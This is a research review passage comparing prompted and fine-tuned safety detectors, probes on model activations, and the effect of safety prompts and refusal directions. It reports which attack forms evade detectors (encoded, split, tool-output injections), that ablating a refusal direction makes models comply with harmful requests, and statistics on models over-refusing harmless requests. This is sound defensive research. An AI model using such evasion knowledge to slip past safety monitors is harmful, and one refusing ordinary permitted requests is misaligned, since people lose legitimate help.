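In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (November 2026), Šuppa and Kopčan took 24 language-processing papers published from 2024 to 2026 and replaced each paper's classifier or ranking method with Jev, a commercial decision model. They kept each paper's test data and scoring, and wrote the questions from the paper's own definitions. Using a prompt alone, Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of 46 test sets. These included all eight test sets where the original method had not learned from the paper's labels, but only four of the 38 where it had.

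Two of the test sets concern safety. Jev scored 87.0% at judging whether a model had refused a request, while the original method, also a prompted model, scored 80.4%. On LifeTox, where the task is to recognise unsafe advice, Jev had an F1 of 78.4 and the original trained method had 96.5.

When Jev fell short, it was most often because the annotators had followed a rule that the label's name does not express. In one hate-speech collection, "Incitement to Violence" also covers posts that promote hate groups. Jev applied the label literally, to 85 posts, while the annotators applied it to 150. An LLM drafted these explanations and an author checked them, so they are less reliable than the scores. A safety policy can have the same problem if its examples contain distinctions that its written instructions leave out.

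Šuppa and Kopčan then gave each approach 500 training labels and a set of validation labels on 13 tasks where Jev had trailed the original method. Automatically searching for better questions and fitting a small classifier to Jev's answers closed a median of 72% of the gap. Fine-tuned encoders closed 59%, and fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, with LoRA closed 97%.

The prompted and fine-tuned models are hard to match here too, because, as the review *Typed Decision Models* (2026) notes, Jev's architecture and training data are not public. But Šuppa and Kopčan also ran Qwen3.8-27B with the questions they had found for Jev, keeping its weights fixed. Fine-tuning the same model did better, closing 97% of the gap compared with 65% for prompting. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the search had tuned the questions for Jev and the two percentages start from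 different baselines, but it is one of the few that test both methods on the same large, recent model.

All these test sets come from the same sources as the original training data, so the results can't show whether Qwen would still lead on data from a new source. Šuppa and Kopčan also chose the papers by hand and deliberately included many hard cases.

### Which differences belong to the method?

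Fine-tuning's advantage on familiar data probably comes from the training itself rather than from differences between the models compared. A fine-tuned model with 400 million weights outperforms a prompted model twenty times larger, and Qwen3.8-27B performs better fine-tuned than prompted. Training can teach a model how a particular group of annotators applied their labels. A short instruction can do this only if its author knows the annotators' rules and writes them down.

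There is weaker evidence that prompting itself causes the prompted models' advantage on unfamiliar data. Mosbach and colleagues found that the advantage disappeared when the models were the same size, and in the Constitutional Classifiers result, fine-tuned models had the advantage when their training data were broad. The gap that Alderete and colleagues measured is better explained by what the larger model had already learned and by the narrowness of a single training collection, though their experiment can't show how much each contributed.

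Fine-tuning itself does seem to create one risk on unfamiliar data. A model can learn the form of its training examples too closely. The celebrity experiment shows this with the model and the information held fixed, and the failure on reworded injections looks similar. More varied training data reduce this risk, so a developer with only one narrow collection of attacks has the most reason to choose a large prompted model.

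## Why do trained detectors fail on data from new sources?

A detector trained on public datasets often learns to recognise which dataset an input came from rather than whether it is malicious. It then scores almost perfectly on new examples from the same sources and much worse on examples from elsewhere. Researchers have studied this most closely in probes, which don't change the model's weights, but fully fine-tuned detectors have the same weakness.

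### Recognising the dataset

Suppose a developer trains a detector on AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, and on the Enron archive of office emails. The detector could learn to look for greetings and signatures, which the emails have and the AdvBench requests don't, rather than learn what makes a request harmful. Looking for greetings and signatures is easier and gets every label right. This is called shortcut learning, where a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in its training data but has nothing to do with what the label means. Testing on a random portion of the same data can't expose the shortcut, because it works there too.

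Public datasets make such shortcuts easy to find. Fomin merged two of the 18 collections, both made up of attempts to extract a password, which left 17. Six of these contain only malicious inputs, five only benign ones, and six both. Fomin then trained a classifier to name the dataset an input came from. It was right 89.1% of the time when it read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, and 96.6% of the time with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a longer list of features, few of them active at once and each meant to represent one concept. Random guessing would be right about 5.6% of the time.

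*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained each of its probes on one malicious dataset and one benign dataset. On held-back examples from the same two datasets, the probes' accuracy was above 98%. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. This shows that a detector can pass the test with hardly any understanding of harm, though it doesn't prove that the probes were counting words.

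### Holding out whole datasets

Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes the benefit of knowing what the test source looks like. Fomin ran it on four models.

| Model whose activations the probe reads | AUC, random split | AUC, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

All four probes look nearly perfect on the random split, which hides the differences between them. The pooled figures also hide large differences between datasets, so a developer can infer little from a good average about how a probe will do on a particular new source. On Llama, the probe's accuracy on the password-extraction attempts was 99.5% when it had trained on others from the same source and 79.4% when it hadn't. On another collection, the drop was only 1.2 points. AdvBench and HarmBench are both lists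 of harmful requests, yet the probe caught 90.8% of one and 42.8% of the other when each was held out. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's injections in tool output, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

Part of the loss comes from the threshold. The best threshold for the Llama probe ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another, so any single threshold works badly on some sources. But on BIPIA, where the injections are in emails, tables and code, the AUC was only 0.655. The probe had lost most of its ability to rank attacks above benign inputs, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

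Single-class datasets, too, are only part of the explanation. Fomin looked separately at five datasets with a more even mix of malicious and benign inputs, where knowing the source doesn't reveal the label. Accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points when they were held out. The attacks in one collection may share templates or phrases that don't appear in another collection's attacks.

### Does the shortcut cause the drop?

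To find shortcuts, Fomin retrained a probe without each dataset in turn and checked which features lost their importance. A probe gives each feature j a weight, and Fomin defines the feature's retention as:

r_j = min_i (w_j^(−i) / w_j)

Here w_j is the feature's weight when the probe trains on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is left out. If removing one dataset cuts a weight from 2 to 0.1, the feature's retention is at most 0.05, and its usefulness depended almost entirely on that dataset. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. They made up 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama and 22 of 50 on Gemma. The Llama share would fall from 28% to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rise to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

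When Fomin removed the 14 Llama features, AUC changed by only 0.1 points. Other features carried much the same information, so Fomin does not claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap.

An experiment by Fomin suggests that the problem is hard to fix because some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to identify its attacks. Fomin found the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the source dataset and deleted them. The probe's accuracy on held-out datasets fell by an average of 1.75 points, when it should have risen if information about the source were separate from information about harm. Deleting 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points. The effect of deleting the source directions varied widely between datasets, with a gain of 21 points on one set of email injections and a loss of 34 on InjecAgent.

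Six other standard remedies did little better. Fomin tried training the detector against a second model that predicts which dataset an input came from, two ways of giving small datasets more weight, balancing the types of attack, balancing malicious and benign inputs, and deleting Gemma's 22 shortcut features. Deleting those features gave the largest gain, 0.7 points. Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively, so better settings might help more.

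### Harmless requests in a harmful form

Wang and colleagues tested more directly what a probe responds to. They trained probes on seven models, using Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, as the benign data and one of two collections of harmful questions as the malicious data. On new datasets, the probes caught 0.4% to 43.4% of the malicious prompts in AdvBench and 0% to 30.5% of those in HarmBench. They did better on the harmless prompts in Dolly, classifying 79% to 95% of them as benign.

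In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. Lowering the threshold is unlikely to fix this. The probe may have learned to flag questions, which would produce this kind of failure. One of the training sets, ForbiddenQuestions, consists of questions, while Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench consist mostly of instructions. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

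Wang and colleagues did test form in another way. They had GPT-4o rewrite the malicious datasets, replacing the harmful words and keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Accuracy on this cleaned data, meaning the share of harmless rewrites that the probes correctly labelled benign, ranged from 8% to 37%, so the probes falsely flagged between 63% and 92% of them.

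GPT-4o then rewrote the same harmless content in a different form, and the probes classified 83% to 100% of it as safe. Since the content was harmless both times, the form of the sentences must have triggered most of the earlier false alarms. The rewrites are somewhat artificial because GPT-4o had instructions to choose words that looked or sounded like the originals, and real users would rarely write some of the results. But the probes also made errors on natural sentences, flagging 40% to 80% of a set of safe questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

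Reading an earlier layer or replacing the probe with a small neural network didn't solve the problem. Whether the underlying model had been trained to follow instructions also made little difference.

### The same models, asked directly

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether each request was safe. The models correctly labelled 99.8% to 100% of the benign prompts and 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful ones. The models could evidently tell the two apart, but the probes had failed to learn this distinction from their activations.

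The comparison favours the prompted models, because AdvBench and HarmBench contain plainly worded requests and developers may well have used these public lists in safety training. Fomin's tests also included disguised attacks. The table below adds the probe to the detectors reported earlier. Each time, Fomin set the probe's threshold to flag the same share of benign inputs as the detector listed above it, and tested the probe only on datasets it had not trained on.

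| Share flagged (%), from Fomin | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Injections in tool output | Extraction attempts | Benign inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7 | 48.5 | 37.3 | – | 100.0 | 0.4 |
| Probe | 45.8 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 24.3 | 11.5 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard | 97.4 | 28.9 | 27.4 | – | 15.2 | 3.0 |
| Probe | 63.9 | 55.6 | 60.4 | 87.9 | 54.1 | 3.0 |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-8B | 85.8 | 60.0 | 7.1 | 21.5 | 31.8 | 4.4 |
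| Probe | 67.0 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 94.5 | 63.4 | 4.4 |

The last two rows are the most informative because the prompted judge and the probe use the same model weights. The judge caught 85.8% of harmful requests but only 7.1% of indirect injections, while the probe caught about 65% of each. Training on other collections helped the probe catch injections that the judge missed with its short instruction, although the judge's score depends heavily on how that instruction is worded. A trained detector can therefore perform much worse on new sources and still beat a prompted one.

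The judge's 85.8% is also well below the 99% or more that Wang and colleagues got from the same model on AdvBench and HarmBench. The two studies worded their prompts differently, and Fomin's version of HarmBench included requests that come with a passage of context.

At the strictest setting, the probe caught only about a fifth of jailbreaks and injections. Fomin states in the introduction that the probe beats all three alternatives on indirect injections at equal false-positive rates, but in the figures it is well behind Prompt Guard 2. But Fomin could not exclude any datasets from the two guards' training, so they may have been trained on some of the sources.

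### Fine-tuned detectors

Tests of released detectors suggest that fine-tuning usually doesn't avoid the shortcuts that a probe finds, although in principle it could, because it can reshape a model's activations. Fomin tested classifiers from ProtectAI and deepset, both fine-tuned from the same small encoder, DeBERTa-v3. ProtectAI's flagged 4.2% of benign inputs and caught 8% of indirect injections. Deepset's flagged most benign inputs along with the attacks.

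The deepset classifier wrongly flagged far more legitimate prompts on data from a new source. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) first ran it on the test portion of the dataset it was trained on, where it caught 98.3% of injections and flagged none of the 56 legitimate prompts. On Akhi's own dataset, it flagged 332 of 418 legitimate prompts.

Akhi also fine-tuned every layer of DeBERTa-v3 on a synthetic dataset that removes two known shortcuts, vocabulary and position. *InjecGuard (2024)* had found that guards of the time labeled inputs malicious just for containing words such as "ignore", so Akhi included harmless prompts that contain those words. To remove the position shortcut, Akhi placed both harmless and malicious instructions inside quoted documents and after them.

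The detector Akhi tested scored 100% on a random split. Akhi then left three types of attack out of the training data: encoded or scrambled text, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, on a test where flagging every input would score 66%. The detector still caught every attack of the types it had trained on. Of the types left out, it caught 88% of the split instructions but only 18% of the encoded attacks.

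Adding just 24 examples of the encoded and split attacks raised accuracy on a test of these attacks and benign prompts from 66.7% to 96.5%. Using more of the original training data or a larger version of the model had no comparable effect. Akhi then tested harmless instructions written in similar forms. The table shows the results for encoded text.

| Encoded instructions flagged (%) | Malicious | Harmless |
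|---|---|---|
| Without the 24 examples | 23.3 | 8.0 |
| With the 24 examples | 96.0 | 90.7 |

These rates give a d' of about 0.7 before and 0.4 after, while c falls from about 1.1 to −1.5. The detector became far more likely to flag encoded text but no better at distinguishing malicious encoded text from benign. All the encoded prompts in its training data were attacks, so the encoding alone predicted the label. A model this small may also be unable to decode such text, in which case it would have little besides the encoding to use. The estimates come from 50 prompts of each kind and three training runs.

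### Attack text and its surroundings

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) reports the broadest test of released detectors. Liu tested fifteen detectors and two prompted judges on the text that an AI agent receives from its tools. The benchmarks include AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulate agents at work, and BIPIA, the set of emails, tables and code that Fomin also used. Liu set a separate threshold for each detector on each benchmark so that it flagged 1% of the benign inputs. Poorly chosen thresholds therefore can't explain the differences in results.

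| Injections caught at a 1% false-positive rate (%) | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Prismor | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
| Prompted Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | 54.3 | 14.9 |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3 | 78.3 | 8.3 |

The detectors' rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were almost unrelated. PIGuard ranked first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo, even though its developers had designed it to avoid the trigger-word shortcut. Liu searched PIGuard's training data and found 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. None contained the attacks used in the test, but they included the same kinds of emails, tables and code that surround those attacks.

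The same search showed that PIGuard had also trained on 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts and not inside tool output. Liu planted all 62 in τ-bench's product records. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the records with an instruction it had seen and 55.8% of those with one it hadn't. The difference means little with only nine unseen instructions, but having seen the attack text gave no visible advantage once its surroundings changed. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu found no attacks shared between its training data and the benchmarks, but it had trained on other injections planted in documents and tool output.

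The context in which harmless text appears also affects how often detectors flag it. At its normal threshold, ProtectAI's second classifier flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% of those in τ-bench. When Liu stripped the field names from AgentDojo's records, leaving only their contents, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20% to 6.7%, and PIGuard still caught almost as many attacks.

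A detector can do worse on a new source without having learned a shortcut, because the new benchmark may be harder or may test for something the detector was never meant to find. The two prompted judges had no detector training, and they also caught far fewer injections on BIPIA than on the agent benchmarks. Liu's prompt was to check whether the text was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested, but many BIPIA attacks only change how the assistant answers.

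### New types of attack from a familiar source

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, found that a fine-tuned detector handled new types of jailbreak well. They fine-tuned BERT on all but one type and tested it on the type left out. Across five types, it caught between 92% and 100% of the jailbreaks. The lowest figure was for appeals to the model's ethics, the type least like the rest.

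However, nearly all the jailbreaks came from one collection, so even the new strategies were written in a style the detector had seen in training. Three of the five types belong to the same family, and most of the type labels came from a classifier that was only a little over 80% accurate. The training data may therefore have included some jailbreaks of the supposedly new type. On familiar types, a classifier based on word frequencies caught 95.7% of jailbreaks, nearly as many as BERT's 98.3%, which suggests that many of the collection's jailbreaks can be recognized by their vocabulary.

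Fomin's results also suggest that a new data source can reduce accuracy more than a new type of attack. Leaving out a whole category of attack lowered the probe's accuracy by only 2.6 points more than leaving out one dataset at a time. The exception was harmful requests, where accuracy fell from 71.1% to 44.6% because the probe could no longer train on AdvBench when tested on HarmBench, or the reverse.

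Even on new sources, a detector can score well without recognizing what makes a prompt harmful. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* trained several detectors on three collections and tested them on others. In one test, all the harmful prompts came from HarmBench and all the benign ones from Alpaca, so a detector could do well by distinguishing the two datasets' styles. Fine-tuned encoders did best on that test, but a simple word-frequency model remained competitive on a harder one, whose benign prompts use the vocabulary of attacks.

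### Pairing attacks with similar harmless text

Guard models that check a model's answers can learn a related shortcut. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that several guards treat refusal wording as a sign that an answer is harmless, because refusals in common training sets are almost always labeled harmless. Guards trained on a more varied set of safe answers relied on this wording much less.

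Fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests can have a similar effect. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) took the harmful requests used in such training and removed only what made them harmful. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. A Llama 3 model without safety training refused 3.6% of these harmless versions. After fine-tuning on the harmful requests and ordinary harmless instructions, it refused 71.4%. It refused fewer, 45.4%, of the looser paraphrases that dropped many details, so refusals became less common as the wording moved away from the training data.

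Xue and colleagues then replaced about 22,000 ordinary instructions in the training data with 248 harmless requests based on the harmful ones. The model's refusal rate on difficult benign prompts fell from 99.9% to 59.2%, while the share of harmful requests it answered on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8%. Refusals are only indirect evidence about detection, but this trade-off is far better than raising the model's threshold for refusal alone would give. The harmless chemistry questions that improved Sharma and colleagues' detectors probably worked the same way, by preventing the detectors from using a request's subject and style to predict its label.

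## What does a prompt change in a model's judgement?

Most models refuse more harmful requests when a safety prompt comes first. The prompt may help the model recognise harm it would otherwise miss, or it may only make the model more likely to refuse requests it already recognises as harmful. Better recognition should raise d', while a greater readiness to refuse should lower c and lead to more refusals of harmless requests. For handwritten safety prompts, most of the evidence suggests that the prompt changes the model's readiness to refuse. The effect is harder to identify in prompted judges, because their prompt also describes what to look for.

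### Matched questions

*On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested both explanations on eight chat models, each with about 7 billion weights. Llama 2 and CodeLlama had received extensive safety training, and most of the others had not.

To rule out the shortcuts that undermine many probes, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write pairs of "How to" questions with the same verb, one harmful and one harmless, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. They dropped pairs if GPT-3.5 refused the harmless question, and checked the rest by hand. The final set had 100 harmful questions averaging 14.0 tokens and 100 harmless ones averaging 13.8, so format, verb and length were almost no help in telling the two kinds apart.

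Zheng and colleagues gave each model every question alone and after each of three safety prompts: Meta's official prompt for Llama 2, a shortened version of it, and Mistral's. They recorded the activations of the top layer at the last token of the input, which they call the hidden state. They then plotted the hidden states in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most.

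Without any safety prompt, a straight line already separated most harmful questions from most harmless ones. All three safety prompts moved both kinds of question in similar directions, without making the separation noticeably clearer. The researchers then measured how often the model refused each question and fitted a second line between refused and answered questions. The prompts usually moved questions at least partly towards the refused side of this line.

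This supports the idea that safety prompts make refusal more likely without improving recognition, but Zheng and colleagues compared the separation by looking at plots. The two plotted dimensions account for 23% to 55% of the variation in the hidden states, depending on the model. They also plotted the next four dimensions, where harmful and harmless questions overlapped with or without a safety prompt. A larger limitation is that every question was plainly harmful or plainly harmless. Recognition was already nearly complete, which left little room for a prompt to improve it, so the experiment provides little evidence about disguised or borderline requests.

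### More refusals of both kinds

The models' answers allow a rough check. Zheng and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question. They counted a harmful question as a failure if the model complied in any of the 20 answers, and a harmless question as a false refusal if it refused in any of them.

With the Llama 2 prompt, the share of harmful questions that the model Vicuna always refused rose from 79% to 95%, and the share of harmless questions it refused at least once rose from 1% to 8%. These rates give a d' of about 3.1 both before and after, while c falls from about 0.76 to −0.12, which means that Vicuna became much more likely to refuse but no better at telling harmful questions from harmless ones.

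The two rates measure slightly different things, because one requires 20 refusals and the other only one. The paper also gives totals for individual answers (2,000 of each kind per condition), which don't have this problem.

| Answers that refuse (%) | Harmful, no prompt | Harmful, Llama 2 prompt | Harmless, no prompt | Harmless, Llama 2 prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 97.05 | 99.70 | 0.25 | 2.40 |
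| CodeLlama | 99.65 | 99.95 | 1.15 | 5.25 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 52.05 | 99.25 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 47.65 | 97.65 | 0 | 0.45 |

By this count, Vicuna's d' is about 4.7 with and without the prompt, but its c falls from about 0.5 to −0.4 with the prompt. CodeLlama's d' also barely changes, from about 5.0 to 4.9.

OpenChat and Mistral look different. The prompt nearly doubled OpenChat's refusals of harmful questions and produced only two false refusals in 2,000 answers. With the usual correction for a rate of zero, its d' would rise from about 3.5 to 5.4. But 3.5 is only a lower bound, because a very low rate of false refusals can't be estimated precisely from 2,000 answers. If OpenChat's criterion for refusing was very strict at first, the prompt could have relaxed it considerably before the model refused any harmless questions. Only Vicuna and CodeLlama had usable rates before the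 prompt, so the behavioural evidence for an unchanged d' comes from two of the eight models.

### A direction for refusal

Experiments that alter a model's activations directly show what a pure change in readiness looks like. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At each layer and at several token positions, they subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones:

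r = mean(harmful activations) − mean(harmless activations)

Of the candidate vectors, r best controlled refusal on separate validation data. Adding r to the activations at its layer made models refuse harmless instructions. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. Removing the activations' component along r at every layer made models answer many of 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which they had refused before.

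The vector r comes from the contrast between harmful and harmless text, so it could represent harm, refusal or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two by comparing two positions in the input: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting marks that follow the instruction. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that a model answered lay close to harmful requests that it refused. At the end of the prompt, the answered harmful requests lay closer to harmless requests that the model also answered. The earlier position therefore mostly reflects harmfulness, and the later one reflects whether the model is about to refuse. In Llama 2, the directions taken from the two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means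 the same direction.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether each direction changes the model's judgement or just its reply. They showed the model a user's request and asked it to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. For a request to make a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the correct answer, "Certainly", to "No". If the direction had made the model judge the request as more harmful, the answer would have stayed "Certainly". The refusal direction evidently produces words of refusal regardless of how harmful the model judges the request to be.

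These results also show a weakness in the plots of safety prompts. Zheng and colleagues read the hidden state at the end of the whole prompt, which mainly encodes refusal. A safety prompt comes before the user's message, so it could have changed how the model represented harm at the end of the instruction, and the plots would not have shown that change directly.

Other work confirms that models often recognise harmful prompts but don't refuse them, so a safety prompt could increase refusals substantially without improving recognition. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe on layer 16 of a model separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.946. Yet 62 of 200 harmful prompts gave a positive danger signal at layer 20 and still led to a harmful answer. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that in a multilingual model, the change in activations that accompanies refusal is nearly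 at right angles to the harm direction at every layer.

Models have more than one refusal direction, however. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of tasks the model can't do. Cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. But adding any of the 11 made models refuse more harmful prompts and more benign ones, with almost the same trade-off between the two. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Joad and colleagues call this a "one-dimensional control knob", which comes close to describing the criterion. Their test was demanding, because they chose prompts so that the unaltered model was wrong on half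 of each kind.

Safety prompts also affect models in ways other than pushing activations along the main direction. Arditi and colleagues edited models' weights so that they could no longer produce activations along it, then sent them harmful requests from HarmBench. The edited Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of the requests without a system prompt and 22.6% with Meta's safety prompt. For the edited 70B model, the prompt reduced compliance from 62.9% to 4.4%. The prompt may have worked through another refusal direction or through a general tendency to follow system prompts. Arditi and colleagues think this tendency is a more likely explanation than the wording alone.

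### Seventy-two prompts and thirteen models

The early studies used only a few safety prompts on models that are now old. In 2026, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 72 system prompts on 13 models. The prompts fall into eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. Each family has three levels of clarity, with three wordings at each level. In the refusal family, a vague prompt contains little more than an instruction to put safety first, an explicit one lists the kinds of request to refuse, and the clearest also explains what to do in doubtful cases.

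Ten open models received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests from HarmBench and XSTest, a set of safe requests that sound dangerous and unsafe ones to contrast with them. A language model labelled every answer, and the researchers calculated d' and c from the refusals. They then measured how much each factor mattered by its partial eta squared:

partial η² = SS(factor) / (SS(factor) + SS(error))

Here SS(factor) is the variation that the factor explains and SS(error) is the variation that no factor explains. A value of 0 means the factor has no effect, and a value near 1 means it leaves little variation unexplained.

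| Partial eta squared | Discriminability (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity | 0.014 | 0.188 |

Prompt family explained far more of the variation in the criterion (c) than in discriminability (d'), but the choice of model explained more of both. Average c was 0.553 with prompts that put answering first and 0.302 with prompts that put refusing first, and it was lower with the refusing-first prompts for all 13 models. For a model with a d' of 2.4, close to the average, that drop in c would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 81% and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%.

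Clearer instructions had the same kind of effect. Average c fell from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.363 for the clearest, although the clearest refusal prompts also tell the model not to refuse harmless analysis. Average d' stayed between 2.35 and 2.41, with no significant differences. A more detailed safety policy is therefore more likely to make a model stricter than to make it better at telling malicious inputs from harmless ones.

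The prompt had a small but real effect on d'. Answering prompts had an average d' of 2.46, compared with 2.28 for clarification prompts and 2.25 for evidence prompts. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, which counted a question in reply to a harmful request as a failure to refuse. Clarification prompts raised the share of answers that asked a question from 32.3% to 47.4%. Across the ten open models, d' ranged from 0.98 to 3.02, so changing the model could alter d' about ten times as much as changing the prompt.

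Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on only 28 to 30 requests each. They repeated the analysis twice, first with just the ten open models and then with all 13 models on 28 requests that every model had answered. Prompt family again explained more of c than of d', with values of 0.360 and 0.063 in the first analysis and 0.215 and 0.060 in the second. But only eight of the 28 requests were unsafe, so the finding is much better established for the open models than for the frontier models.

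The analysis could also miss real improvements. It assumes that a prompt family has the same effect on every model, so if a prompt improved discrimination in some models and worsened it in others, most of that variation would count as error. The differences in d' did vary in direction between models. Also, none of the 72 prompts came from an optimiser searching for better discrimination.

Refusal rates alone don't show what happened inside the models. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) explains why, using prompts that hide a request in an encoding. A change might damage the model's representation of harm, or it might leave that representation intact and disrupt only its later use. The refusal rate would look the same in both cases. The first fault requires more or better safety data, while the second requires repairing the link between recognizing harm and refusing.

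The drawback of a safety prompt is even clearer in models that take images. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that safety prompts gave limited and inconsistent gains in refusing harmful requests. They also raised refusals of benign requests, up to 43.7% for Qwen3-VL on one benchmark.

### Telling a judge what to look for

The strongest evidence that a prompt can improve discrimination comes from Fomin, who used Llama-3.1-8B as a judge with four instructions and tested each on about 10,000 inputs from three collections of indirect injections and three benign collections. The last two columns below are calculated from the rates.

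| Judge's prompt | Injections flagged (%) | Benign flagged (%) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 11.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Names indirect injection | 23.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Three examples | 46.0 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| "Security analyst" role | 93.0 | 18.9 | 2.4 | −0.3 |

A fifth prompt, which told the judge to reason before answering, never produced a usable label.

The security-analyst prompt caught more than eight times as many injections as the plain instruction, and d' more than doubled. Its false-positive rate averaged 18.9% but varied widely between sources. It flagged 40.6% of the ordinary instructions in OpenOrca and 91.1% of the benign emails in BIPIA.

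The injections sit inside emails, tables, code and tool output, while much of Fomin's benign data consists of ordinary instructions and questions. A judge that flagged nearly every email would catch most injections in emails and still score well overall if enough of the benign inputs were something else. Within BIPIA's emails, a judge that caught 93% of attacks and flagged 91.1% of benign messages would have a d' of about 0.1. To reach even the plain instruction's d' of 1.0 with the same false-positive rate, it would have to catch 99% of attacks. Fomin doesn't report the detection rate for those emails separately, or how many inputs each benign collection supplied. The rise in d' to 2.4 is therefore poor evidence that the judge had learned to tell an injected email from a normal one.

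Naming the attack in the prompt gives better evidence that a prompt can change more than the judge's criterion. It more than doubled the detection rate and cut false alarms from 1.4% to 0.5%, whereas a change of criterion alone would move both rates in the same direction. The judge's labels fit the data better, but some of the gain could come from flagging more documents and fewer ordinary requests, since the figures for this prompt aren't broken down by source.

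This is probably because the plain instruction had the judge look for the wrong thing. A judge looking for harmful content is unlikely to flag an injected instruction with harmless wording. Telling the judge about indirect injection directs it to a different feature of the same input, one the model may already have been able to detect. If so, a prompt can raise d' for one kind of attack without giving the model any new ability, and the gain should be largest where the original instruction described the task badly.

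*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports a related effect in models that answer requests. In its tests, the model can find the harmful request only by combining information scattered through a long text. A system prompt telling the model to consider the harm of the combined information made all three tested models safer. On 100 benign but sensitive requests, the prompt's effect on refusals varied by model. The prompt may have led some models to combine the information and check it for harm when they otherwise would not have, but a greater readiness to refuse could explain part of the gain.

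### A soft prompt that pushes both ways

If safety prompts push every request towards refusal, a better prompt would push harmful requests towards it and harmless ones away. Zheng and colleagues trained a soft prompt to do this, with a method they call Directed Representation Optimization (DRO). Training goes as follows:

1. Reduce the hidden states of the 200 matched questions to four dimensions.
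2. Fit a function f that predicts from those four numbers how likely the model is to refuse.
3. Start the soft prompt from the token embeddings of a written safety prompt.
4. Run each question with the original prompt and with the trained one, and compute how far f has moved.
5. Adjust the soft prompt to raise f for harmful questions and lower it for harmless ones.

Write x₀ for the hidden state under the original prompt, x for the hidden state under the trained one, and Δ = f(x) − f(x₀) for the movement towards refusal. The refusal loss for one question is:

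L_r = −l · log σ(Δ) − (1 − l) · log(1 − σ(Δ))

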